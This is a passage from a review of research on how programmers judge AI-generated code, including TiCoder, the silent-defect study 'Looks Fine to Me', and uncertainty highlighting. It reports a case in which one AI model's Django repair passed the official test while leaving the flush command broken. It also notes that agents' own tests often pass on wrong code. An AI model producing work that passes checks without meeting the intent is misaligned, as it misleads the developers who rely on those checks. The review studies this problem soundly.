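This mistake is serious because TiCoder removes every candidate that disagrees with the user, including all the correct ones. Only wrong candidates remain, so the user can avoid over-reliance only by rejecting all of them. Based on the group sizes inferred above, wrong answers to tests seem to account for four of the output version's six failures. The other two participants, both in the product task, answered the tests correctly but picked the wrong code.

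The 0 on the screen happened to be right, so this result doesn't show that judging an answer is easier than supplying one. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved a test that expected 3. In the underscore task, however, both tests had wrong expected results, such as true for Hello_world, and everyone using the pass/fail version rejected them, though these errors were fairly obvious. The researchers recommend letting users skip a question so that they don't have to guess when unsure.

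### The evaluation with a simulated user

To measure how often TiCoder finds correct code across many problems, which a study with fifteen people and three tasks can't show, Fakhoury and colleagues used the 427 problems in a cleaned-up version of MBPP and the 164 in HumanEval, a similar set from OpenAI. Each language model wrote 100 candidate programs and 50 tests per problem. The benchmark's reference solution stood in for the user. The answer to a test was "yes" if the solution produced the result in the test, "no" if it produced a different one, and "undefined" if it crashed. The researchers measured first-answer accuracy, the share of problems for which the top program in the final list passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

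The table gives results for the output version on MBPP, in percent. Its last column shows how often at least one of the 100 candidates was correct. This is an upper limit, because TiCoder can only select from the candidates, not repair them.

| Model | No questions | One question | Five questions | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-6B | 14.9 | 39.6 | 66.6 | 69.6 |
| code-davinci-002 | 48.3 | 77.0 | 87.7 | 89.8 |
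| GPT-3.5-turbo | 61.9 | 78.2 | 81.8 | 84.8 |
| GPT-4-32k | 67.1 | 84.8 | 85.8 | 87.4 |

After five questions, every model in the table is within about three points of its limit. For GPT-4-32k, nearly all of the gain comes from the first question.

Fakhoury and colleagues report an average gain of about 46 percentage points within five questions, but their detailed results show a smaller one. Averaged over all seven models and both benchmarks, the gain is 33.5 points for the output version and 26.3 for the pass/fail version. The two GPT-4 models gained only 16 to 22 points with the output version. The four older models that were not built for chat gained about 44, so the 46-point figure may come from an earlier evaluation without the chat models.

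Even these gains are not all due to the user's answers. The starting figures use a weak baseline, a random pick from 100 deliberately varied candidates. Lahiri and colleagues provide better baselines for Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, on MBPP. A random pick was correct 48.2% of the time, while a single Codex answer with the randomness turned off was correct 61.6% of the time. CodeT, a method that ranks candidates by generated tests without asking anyone, reached 63.7%, and TiCoder with one pass/fail question reached 70.7%. The question therefore added about seven points over automatic ranking, compared with 22 over a random pick. On HumanEval, CodeT beat TiCoder's standard setup with one question (58.5% against 55.3%), though TiCoder overtook it with a second question.

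Unlike real users, the simulated user also never makes a mistake about what the code should do. If someone has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, and the mistakes are independent, they will get all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A single wrong answer may remove every correct program. More questions can therefore make the result worse for a real user, even as they keep improving it for the simulated one. For this reason, the researchers describe their figures as an upper bound.

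### Newer models that agree on the wrong answer

TiCoder was designed for models whose candidates often differ. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied three newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3. They found that these models often interpret a request the same way every time they write the program. The models consistently chose a wrong interpretation on over 10% of MBPP problems, 3% of HumanEval problems and 32% of problems in the LiveCodeBench coding benchmark. The rate could rise above 50% when requests were incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory.

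One MBPP problem is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The correct answer in the tests is the largest whole number, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 always wrote code that returned the largest number of either kind. If every candidate behaves the same way, they all pass or all fail any given test, so every test scores 0. TiCoder then can't rank a test on a list containing decimals above one that reveals nothing. If it happened to ask about such a list, the user's answer would eliminate every candidate, which would be a useful warning but would leave the user without any code.

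Candidates may also differ on something the user doesn't care about, and TiCoder then asks about it. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, tries to avoid both problems. A model first lists the points that a request leaves open, then writes two programs meant to differ on just one of them. The method keeps an input only if the two programs give different results for it, and the user chooses between those results. With each of two models, this produced an input that separated the two intended readings for 37 of 40 test problems. Mitsui did not measure how well people answer such questions or how long they take. Mitsui is an independent researcher and relied heavily on a language model to run the experiments and draft the paper.

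### Other ways of asking

Typing in the right result may be a poor way for people to express what they want. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared it with answering multiple-choice questions. The paper's tool, Socrates, groups candidate programs by how they behave in a given situation and offers each behaviour as an option. For example, it might ask what the program should do if a table contains several rows for the same user, and offer one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record.

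Eighteen computer science students answered multiple-choice questions from Socrates and questions from older tools that asked for the correct output for a specific input. They were right 88.5% of the time with Socrates and 64.1% with the older tools (p < 0.001), and took about as long with both. The gap was small for tables (93.8% against 86.7%) but large for image searches (92.3% against 57.8%), where participants had to inspect photographs and often missed something. The tasks covered tables, structured data and images, with programs in small specialised languages, so the percentages may not carry over to ordinary Python code. With a simulated user who always answered correctly, Socrates found the right program in all 157 benchmark tasks, so this simulation too overstates how well a tool would work with people.

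*ClarifyGPT* (2023) describes a system that asks clarifying questions in words rather than through tests, and its evaluation used answers from real participants. With these answers, GPT-4's first-answer accuracy on the cleaned-up version of MBPP reached 80.8%, a reported improvement of 13.87% over GPT-4 without questions. This measures the quality of the code the model wrote after receiving the answers, not whether participants could tell good code from bad.

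*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a code editor extension that asks yes/no questions about the design before a coding agent writes anything. For example, it might ask whether authors should be able to see who reviewed their paper. Aporia keeps the answers in an editable list and turns each into a set of tests that the agent's code must pass.

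Fourteen programmers, six of them professionals, used Aporia for one task and Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, for another. Both tools ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Participants had 25 minutes per task to extend a web application for managing conference papers, for instance by restricting who could see what. Without looking at the code or the application, they then described the rules they had implemented, and the researchers compared these descriptions with what the code did. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, although anyone could still open the PDF files.

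On average, 4.7% of the rules that participants described contradicted the code when they had used Aporia, compared with 12.1% when they had used Claude Code. The researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for task and order, estimates a reduction of 79% (95% confidence interval 45% to 92%). Workload ratings did not differ significantly. The study measured a different outcome from the TiCoder study, since participants did not have to accept or reject the code, but someone who knows what code does can better decide whether to keep it.

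The tests seem to have contributed little to this result. Eleven of the 14 participants said they did not always engage with them, and one found them too long to check. Participants rated the list of decisions more useful, giving it an average of 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the tests. One participant also admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of the questions.

TiCoder's two short questions require much less reading than Aporia's sets of tests. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, proposes comparing a few targeted questions with asking developers to approve every test, but no one seems to have run that experiment yet. The closest work is *Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (2026), which describes a planned study of CURRANTE, a tool that lets participants inspect, regenerate or delete generated tests before a model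 writes the function. One planned measure is how long participants take to reach code that passes all the tests. Since they can delete tests, that measure alone won't show whether the code does what they wanted.

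## Passing and failing checks on an agent's code

TiCoder's users see each test and judge whether its expected result is right, but a programmer using a coding agent may see only that the tests have passed. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of 17 developers who use agents at work, reports that the developers found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that the code was correct. That is reasonable if the tests cover everything that matters, but by definition they miss silent defects.

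*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared how people deal with silent defects and with defects that make a check fail. The idea came from interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. One stopped checking an AI's work once it seemed to be doing a good job. Several didn't notice they had been careless until something went visibly wrong, such as when an article the AI had cited turned out not to exist.

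### The experiment

The 36 participants were between 19 and 35 years old. Six rated themselves as beginners in Python, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced. In each of six tasks, they had to get a coding agent to write one function, such as one that adds up a member's charges or builds a waiting list for a class.

Participants could open a brief with all the requirements at any time. The agent wrote its code directly into the file, where participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own inputs or ask the agent about it. They also had to run a set of hidden pre-merge checks, which are automated tests that code must pass before it joins the shared version of a program. They could not move on to the next task until the code passed. Participants were told in the instructions that these checks tested only the basics, so a program could pass and still break a requirement or fail on an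 unusual input.

The researchers controlled the agent's initial code for each of the six tasks. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect and passed the checks, and in the remaining two it had a blatant defect that made the checks fail, with a comment explaining what was wrong. Each participant did one task of each kind in a first round, then another of each kind, in the same order, in a second round. The order varied between participants. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had done.

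### How many defects people repaired

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable data, or 39%. In the other 43 cases they handed in a wrong program, so the over-reliance rate was 61%, even though the instructions had warned them about the limits of the checks. The rate depended heavily on the defect:

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Mean time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merges two classes when one starts exactly as the other ends | 1 of 12 | 8.7 |
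| Attendance | Drops a member from the second class they attend | 3 of 12 | 7.3 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first reading in the list, not the latest by time | 4 of 12 | 7.9 |
| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first request in the list, not the earliest by time | 5 of 11 | 6.4 |
| Tags | Treats HIIT and hiit as different tags when sorting | 6 of 12 | 10.1 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 6.1 |

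With six other defects the overall figure could easily have been 20% or 60%, so the 39% says little about silent defects in general.

Dissanayake and colleagues write that participants "readily identified" the faults in visibly failing code, but they give no repair rate. They have usable outcomes for 71 of the 72 tasks but do not report how many ended in a correct program. Repair was not always quick. In the one task without a recorded outcome, the participant took ten turns with the agent and ran the checks six times.

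A large gap between the repair rates for blatant and silent defects would not isolate the effect of showing test results. Participants needed a pass to move on, so they had to deal with a visible failure but could hand in a silent defect at once. The comment also told them what was wrong. And the blatant defects were much cruder. In Conflicts, for example, the function returned nothing, which anyone who ran it would have noticed without a check.

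The experiment also does not establish that the passing checks caused people to miss the silent defects. One participant said they had assumed the code was correct once the checks passed. But everyone with a silent defect saw a pass, and they might have missed just as many without any checks. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same faulty code with and without showing them that the checks had passed.

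The paper also doesn't report whether participants damaged or needlessly rewrote the correct code in the other two tasks. Like Tang's experiment, it therefore measures over-reliance but not under-reliance.

### Where the checking broke down

The most useful part of the study is its account of how far people got before they went wrong. The researchers went through participants' messages to the agent, the inputs they tried and the logs of their actions, and worked out which of these stages each silent-defect task had reached:

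| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) | Both rounds (71 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did any check beyond the required one | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Repaired it | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Repaired it by any route | 10 | 18 | 28 |

The last row adds two repairs that did not happen this way. According to the main text, both came from reading and editing the code by hand, but a figure caption attributes one to a generic check.

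The billing task shows how the stages differ. The function should add up approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges, but the agent's version left out refunds as well. With some invented amounts, three possible tests would give these results:

| Test input | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Approved charge of $40, cancelled charge of $25 | $40 | $40 |
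| Approved charge of $40, refund of $40 | $0 | $40 |

Rerunning an ordinary example like the first is a generic check and would not expose the fault. The second test is specific to the task, because mishandled cancellations are a plausible error, but the fault is elsewhere. Only a test with a refund would expose it. The participant must then notice that $40 is wrong, correct the code and confirm the repair. A careful reader could also find the fault without running the code.

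Participants ran no check beyond the required one for 6 of the 43 missed defects, and only generic checks for another 23, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work. In 5 cases, the participant investigated a plausible but unrelated risk. In another 5, the evidence was on the screen but the participant didn't see what it meant. In the remaining 4, the participant recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

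So people most often failed by never picking a relevant risk to check. Of the 40 who did pick one, 35 produced evidence that revealed the error, 30 of those 35 understood it, and 26 of those 30 repaired the code. In terms of the inequality in the first section, a generic check has a cost c, but its chance d of catching the error is close to zero. Making such checks faster, as LEAP does for running code, would not help much unless people also chose better inputs.

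These counts are approximate, partly because sorting checks into generic and relevant ones takes judgement. A second researcher independently coded about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first 75% of the time. The logs would also record little about someone who silently read the code and thought about refunds.

Choosing a good test takes some programming knowledge, and skill seemed to matter. Beginners resolved 17% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57% (p = 0.041), although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

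Some participants also had the agent do the checking. One copied the instructions into the chat and asked it to handle edge cases, and another had it write tests and then ran them. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), a position paper, argues that tests are no longer independent evidence when the same AI writes both the tests and the code. An agent that has mistaken refunds for cancellations may well write a test that expects $40. The programmer then has to read the tests instead of the code to check that they match the intention.

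Agents are also poor at foreseeing their own silent defects, which let the program run but return a wrong answer. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) found that, across eleven models, agents anticipated 12.5% of these defects, compared with 18.5% of those that raise an error. A general request to look for mistakes is therefore unlikely to replace a test that the programmer has chosen for a reason. One participant in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case, tried mixing them, and found the fault.

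### Confidence and time

As in O'Brien's survey, people's confidence was poor evidence that they had checked the program well. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a silent defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was 4.30 for resolved defects and 4.12 for missed ones in the first round, and 4.22 and 3.94 in the second. In Conflicts, where 11 of 12 people handed in a wrong program, average confidence was 4.08.

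Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat better at distinguishing resolved defects from missed ones. Participants rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions at 4.14 on average when they had resolved the defect and 3.49 when they had missed it. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on average for the task they resolved (p = 0.014). However, participants gave these ratings after finishing, so catching a bug may have made them feel more thorough.

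The difference in time was larger. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks in which they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it (p < 0.001). Much of this difference may be because participants who found the defect then had to repair it, test the repair and run the checks again, so the result doesn't establish that programmers should slow down. Comparing only the time up to discovery would partly solve this problem, but the paper doesn't report it.

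The average times for each task don't suggest that time alone is enough to find a defect either. People spent 8.7 minutes on Conflicts, where almost everyone missed the defect, and only 6.1 on Billing, where most found it. Someone can spend a long time on Conflicts without ever trying two classes that meet at exactly the same minute.

Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants spent 62% of the time not typing in resolved tasks and 43% in missed ones. They suggest that people were pausing to read and reason. This is plausible, but people may also have stopped typing while they waited for the agent to write a repair. Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their pulse and breathing, but neither device's data reliably distinguished people who found a defect from people who missed it.

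### After feedback and after a visible failure

The share of silent defects that participants resolved rose from 27.8% in the first round (10 of 36) to 51.4% in the second (18 of 35). They were no more likely to do an extra check in the second round (over 91% did in each), but their checks seem to have been better targeted, and they understood the results better. Of the participants who had evidence that revealed the defect, 11 of 15 recognised it in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. After adjusting for the task, recognition (p = 0.005) and repair (p = 0.009) improved significantly, but choosing a relevant check (p = 0.170) and producing evidence that revealed the defect (p = 0.078) did not.

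Seeing the results of the first round may have caused this improvement. One participant had thought that all three solutions were fine, learned that one had failed, and then suspected a trap in the remaining tasks. But by then everyone had also practised on three tasks with the same interface, and there was no control group without feedback to separate its effect from that of practice. The wariness also might not last in ordinary work, where suggestions don't usually contain planted errors. Average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

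The researchers had also expected a visible failure to make people more careful with the next task, but overall participants resolved about the same share of silent defects that came before the visible failure (38.9%) as of those that came after it (40%). They resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after the visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between (p = 0.046). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly makes people more alert and that one success is enough to make them complacent again. They call the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive, because the second group had only six people.

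Fading alertness also doesn't explain why detection fell to 9%. If the effect of a failure simply wore off, detection should return to roughly its level before the failure, about 39%. The 50% rate immediately after a failure is not far enough above 39% to rule out chance, so the contrast between 50% and 9% depends mostly on the 9%, which comes from six people. The result survived an adjustment for task difficulty (p = 0.020), but those six may just have been less careful or less skilled. The counts also don't quite add up, as 12 and 1 make 13 of 35, or 37%, while the reported 40% implies 14.

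### What a passing check shows

A pass shows that the code gave the expected results on the tested inputs. It doesn't show that the code handles other inputs correctly, and sometimes it doesn't even show that the code does what the test was written to check.

*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) gives an example of the latter from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Programs often hold text in memory before sending it on, and a flush command sends it at once. In one part of Django, calling flush did not flush the underlying output, and two AI models tried to fix this. Devstral Small 2 repaired the command, while Qwen3-Coder left it broken and made the program flush after every write instead.

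Both repairs passed the official test, which writes some text, calls flush, writes more text and then checks whether a flush has happened at any point. In Qwen's version, writing the text was enough to trigger a flush. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes and then called the flush command, only Devstral's repair worked. Qwen's version also crashed with outputs that accept text but have no flush command, which had worked before the repair. This is a single case with two fairly small models, but the fault arose naturally, unlike the seeded defects in the experiment, and a programmer who knew only that both repairs passed the test could not have told them apart.

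The value of a pass depends on who wrote the tests and what they cover. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents add features to a program in stages, compares the agents' own tests with a hidden set. The agents finished 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing. Of these, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests, compared with 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test. A pass on the agent's own tests would therefore have raised a programmer's estimate that the code was right by only a few percentage points. After a stage that had gone wrong, a pass was if anything a bad sign, because only 24.5% of the stages that then ended with passing tests also passed the hidden ones. Tests that other people wrote and have used for years may well be more informative, and a failing check is still a useful reason to look again.

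Tests of the finished code also miss harm an agent does while working, such as deleting data or reading a file that contains passwords. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely.

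### Showing which requirements remain unchecked

Dissanayake and colleagues propose that future tools show what a passing check establishes, highlight the requirements that no test has covered, and help people create and interpret a relevant test. In the billing task, such a tool might show that the tests covered approved and cancelled charges but not refunds. This would help people decide where to look, the stage at which most participants went wrong. The researchers did not build or test such a tool. They suggest trying it after failures, when an agent hands over important work, or when the existing checks cover little, because constant reminders would undo some of the benefit of delegating.

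Finding the gaps automatically may be feasible. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) describes a method that compares the tests with the request instead of with the code. It directs a language model's attention to one requirement at a time and checks whether the model then assigns a higher probability to a test. If so, the method counts the requirement as covered. In the paper's example, only the third of three tests covers the third of three requirements, so the method would flag that requirement if the test were missing. Because the method starts from the request, it can also flag behaviour that the agent left out of the code, which would not show up in a measure of how much code the tests run.

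A list of covered requirements can still mislead. In Conflicts, a test with two clearly overlapping classes would cover the requirement to merge overlapping classes, and the tool might report no gap. The defect appears only when one class ends at the moment the next begins, so the list would have to include that boundary as a separate item. The display might therefore help most with faults like the one in Billing, which three quarters of participants found anyway. The *FeatureArc* results also suggest that coverage helps, but not a great deal. When the agents' checks addressed all the stated criteria, 54.9% of stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 42.1% when they addressed only some.

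The closest experiment with people tested an agent that browses the web, not one that writes code. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge whether the agent had answered questions correctly. Each judged four answers with an ordinary record of the agent's steps and four with an interface that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The interface marked requirements as completed (green tick), unknown (yellow question mark) or contradicted (red cross).

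Participants who spotted a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary one. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the ordinary one, a difference of two decisions out of 48. Based on the published averages, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers in both conditions, so the gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.82 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.64 with the ordinary one.

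Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks were partly responsible. The ticks were based on the agent's own reasoning, so an error in that reasoning could put a tick beside an unmet requirement. An aid that flagged only untested requirements would have no ticks, but programmers might read a missing flag the same way.

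## Highlighting the parts of a suggestion that may be wrong

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people most often missed a silent defect because they never checked the behaviour it affected. An editor could guide them by colouring the parts of a suggestion most likely to be wrong, much as a spell checker underlines words. Programmers could then read the few marked parts closely and skim the rest. This saves effort only if the marked parts contain the errors, so how a tool chooses what to mark matters more than how it displays the marks.

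### Two ways to choose what to highlight

A language model writes code one token at a time, where a token is a small piece of text such as a symbol, a short word or part of a longer one. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. The probability of the token it picked is that token's generation probability. The simplest highlighting method marks the tokens with a low generation probability. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model has to calculate the probabilities anyway. OpenAI's online playground for its models already offered such a display in 2022.

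A token's low probability shows that the model had several plausible ways to continue, which doesn't mean that it chose a bad one. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposed highlighting the tokens that a programmer is most likely to change or delete. The model that writes the code doesn't supply the likelihood of an edit, so a separate edit model would have to predict it from records of what programmers changed in similar situations.

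Suppose a programmer asks for code that converts seconds to hours, and the assistant suggests this line:

`elapsed_hours = seconds / 60`

The constant should be 3600. The table shows what the two methods might do with the line. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity each name counts as one token.

| Token | Generation probability | Marked if below 0.7 | Chance of an edit | Marked if above 60% |
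|---|---|---|---|---|
| elapsed_hours | 0.15 | yes | 5% | no |
| seconds | 0.95 | no | 3% | no |
| / | 0.90 | no | 5% | no |
| 60 | 0.92 | no | 90% | yes |

The model could just as well have called the variable hours, duration or time_in_hours. These names split the probability, so whichever one the model picks looks uncertain. The number 60 often follows "seconds /" in existing code, so the model gives it a high probability even though it is wrong here. Highlights based on generation probability would therefore mark a harmless name instead of the error.

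### The experiment with 30 programmers

Vasconcelos and colleagues compared three versions of an assistant. One showed plain code, one highlighted improbable tokens, and one highlighted tokens that people were likely to edit. The 30 participants worked for a large US technology company. Half had more than five years of Python experience, but 16 had never used an AI code completion tool. Each participant used all three versions, one per task, and the researchers randomised the task order and which version was used for each task.

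The tasks came from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. OpenAI's Codex had written one suggestion for each task in June 2022, and everyone saw the same three suggestions. All of them contained errors:

| Task | Errors in the suggestion | Probability highlights | Edit-based highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ugly Number: check whether a number has no prime factors except 2, 3 and 5 | Syntax that Python doesn't have, a wrong function name and an unnecessary block, but sound overall logic | Missed the more obvious errors and marked harmless tokens | Marked these errors and the unnecessary block |
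| Base 7: write a number in base 7 | An extra 0 in every result | Marked correct words such as "if" and "return" | Marked only the 0 |
| Most Common Word: find the most frequent word that isn't on a banned list | A type that the code hadn't imported, and a misused dictionary function | Marked the misused function, but also a comment and correct code | Marked the two errors and nothing else |

To make the comparison fair, the researchers chose thresholds so that both versions coloured about the same amount of text. The edit-based version coloured every token that at least four of six people had changed in an earlier session, a total of 203 characters across the three tasks. The probability version coloured every token with a generation probability below 0.694, a total of 205 characters. Because of a bug, the probability version wrongly coloured three tokens and missed two, but four of these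 five tokens were very close to the threshold.

Participants had up to ten minutes per task to turn the suggestion into working code. They could run the code and a set of tests whenever they liked. The study therefore measured how well people repaired code they could see was failing, which is easier than judging a suggestion without tests. Since no suggestion was correct, the study also couldn't show whether highlights lead people to change or reject good code.

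### What the highlights improved

The p-values in the table come from tests of whether the three versions differ at all. When a test was significant, the researchers then compared the versions in pairs.

| | Plain code | Probability highlights | Edit-based highlights | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 | 0.002 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 0.145 |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 | 0.009 |
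| Suggested tokens left unchanged | 79.3% | 79.8% | 75.3% | 0.164 |
| Workload (0–100) | 49.5 | 46.4 | 43.5 | 0.228 |
| Usefulness of the suggestion (1–7) | 4.13 | 4.27 | 4.31 | 0.679 |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 | < 0.001 |
| Rank (1 is best) | 2.03 | 2.10 | 1.87 | 0.068 |

Probability highlights were not significantly better than plain code on any measure. Participants took slightly longer with them (p = 0.511) and passed fewer tests. They left 73.9% of the highlighted tokens unchanged, compared with 76.8% of the same tokens in plain code, so the highlights hardly affected what they edited. One participant saw so many highlights that they ignored them as noise.

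People finished about a minute sooner with edit-based highlights than with probability highlights (p = 0.003). They also finished 40 seconds sooner than with plain code, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.066). Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise the result as faster task completion, but this is firmly established only in comparison with probability highlights. The time limit may have hidden a larger effect, because participants ran out of time in 70% of attempts with plain code or probability highlights, compared with 44% with edit-based highlights.

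Participants also typed less with the edit-based version, adding 92 characters to the suggestion on average, compared with 149 for plain code (p = 0.010). They left 35.3% of the marked tokens unchanged, while people with plain code left 53.5% of the same tokens unchanged. The paper also reports that participants left more of the unmarked tokens unchanged (87.1%) than people with plain code did (79.3%), but the 79.3% covers all tokens, including the ones that most needed changing. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that people with plain code also kept about 87% of the tokens that the edit-based version left unmarked. The highlights therefore seem to have led people to edit the marked tokens more without changing how they treated the rest.

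Participants passed the most tests with edit-based highlights in all three tasks, but the overall difference in final correctness could easily be due to chance. If each of the 30 attempts per version counted as a pass or a fail, the 12-point difference between edit-based highlights and plain code would have a standard error of about 13 points, so the data would be compatible with anything from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 37. This estimate ignores that the same people used both versions, but it shows that the experiment can establish little about correctness in either direction. Experience with Python made a much larger difference, as people with less than a year of it passed 8.3% of the tests and people with more than five years passed 51.5%.

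Even a significant gain would have been hard to interpret as better judgement. In Base 7 and Most Common Word, everyone who finished before the time limit passed all the tests, whichever version they used, so the scores mostly reflect who finished in time. In Ugly Number, people who finished early passed 100% of the tests with plain code, 50% with edit-based highlights and 33% with probability highlights. Few people can have finished early, so this difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that highlights made participants more careful.

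Thirteen people ranked the edit-based version first, nine chose plain code, and eight chose the probability highlights. This ranking is a poor measure of the highlights because each version came with a different task and people mostly judged the code. One participant ranked the edit-based version last "by a long shot" and the probability version first because the probability version had given them Python code that worked. The usefulness ratings measure the highlights more directly, and even the edit-based highlights scored only 3.92, close to the middle of the scale.

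### Where the edit predictions came from

The edit model took its probabilities directly from people's edits, so it was not a model in the usual sense. Before the main experiment, nine other employees of the same kind of company repaired the suggestions, with six people working on each task and tests to check their repairs. A token's edit probability was the share of those six people who changed it, deleted it or commented it out. For example, if five of them had deleted the extra 0 in Base 7, its probability would have been 5/6, or 83%.

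The edit-based version thus relied on edits people had already made to the same code. In Most Common Word, it marked the smallest set of changes that would make the code correct. Participants had something close to an answer key for where the errors were, though not for how to fix them. The experiment still found no reliable gain in correctness. Its positive results on time and edits are best read as showing what nearly ideal highlights can do when the programmer also has tests.

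A deployed tool couldn't work this way, because nobody has yet repaired the suggestion it is about to show. It would need a model that learns from past edits and predicts edits to new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues think companies could train one on the data that assistants such as Copilot already collect about how people edit suggestions. They didn't build one because they first wanted to know whether good highlights would have any effect. It is not yet known whether a general edit model would be accurate enough to produce the same benefits.

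Such records would also be less informative than the ones in the study. Programmers change code for style, so the model might learn to mark names that people like to replace. More seriously, programmers don't fix mistakes they don't notice, so many defects would count as good code in the records. A model trained on ordinary edits may therefore be weakest at finding the errors that programmers most need help finding.

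A related problem is that highlights can't mark missing code, and several participants said they assumed unmarked code was correct. In Base 7, deleting the highlighted 0 made the code pass all the tests, but it still failed in one special case that neither the tests nor the suggestion covered. Three of the nine people with edit-based highlights submitted this version, as did three of ten with probability highlights and two of eleven with plain code. These numbers are too small to show that the highlights caused the mistake. Among the people who made it, those with edit-based highlights submitted soonest, after 6.84 minutes on average, compared with 7.53 for plain code and 9.05 for probability highlights.

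### What programmers wanted from highlights

After the tasks, the researchers interviewed participants and showed them pictures of other designs. Participants disliked a single score for the whole suggestion. A score of 80% or 90% doesn't show where to look, and one participant pointed out that anything below 100% still has to be debugged. They wanted marks granular enough to narrow the search, but marks on single tokens could be too fine. Some suggested colouring a line or a block of code that does one job.

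People who used the edit-based highlights often knew where the problem was but not whether to delete the token, add something or rewrite the line, and many asked for an explanation of what might be wrong. They saw little use in a menu of alternative tokens, since typing a missing colon is quicker than choosing it from a list, but thought alternatives for whole lines might help. *HiLDe* (2025) describes a later tool that combines highlights with explanations of alternatives the programmer can select.

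Highlights should be understandable without requiring people to interpret exact probabilities. Almost all participants rejected a design that displayed these probabilities, while several liked darker and lighter shading as a guide to what to read first. Some participants found the idea of uncertainty itself confusing and wondered why an assistant would show code it had marked as wrong.

Finally, participants didn't want to be overwhelmed. One said, "I don't want to see a sea of color in front of me." They asked for a slider to control how much the tool highlighted, and preferred no suggestion to one covered in highlights. They also disliked highlights that kept changing as they edited, and would rather press a button to update them. Participants were reacting to pictures, so their preferences don't show which design would lead to better decisions.

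A slider may also be necessary for technical reasons. In *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025) measured how well 18 language models predicted existing code from 881 GitHub projects. The models were generally less confident on Shell scripts than on Java, and confidence also varied by model. With a fixed threshold such as 0.694, a tool would probably colour more of a Shell script than of a Java program even if both were correct.

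### Calibrated confidence

An ideal highlighting tool would give each line a calibrated probability of needing a change, meaning one that matches how often such lines actually need changing. For example, a tool that gives 20 lines a 60% chance and another 80 lines a 10% chance is well calibrated if about 12 of the 20 and 8 of the 80 turn out to need a change.

Calibration alone doesn't make a tool useful. Another tool could give all 100 lines a 20% chance. It would be perfectly calibrated, as 20 of the 100 lines need a change, but it wouldn't tell the programmer where to look. The Brier score helps to distinguish the two tools. It is the average of

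(predicted probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the line needed a change and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The tool that always gives 20% scores 0.16, and the one that separates the lines scores 0.12. The skill score expresses the improvement as a share of the uninformative tool's score:

skill = (0.16 − 0.12) / 0.16 = 0.25.

A perfect tool would have a skill of 1, and a negative skill means that giving every line the average would have been better.

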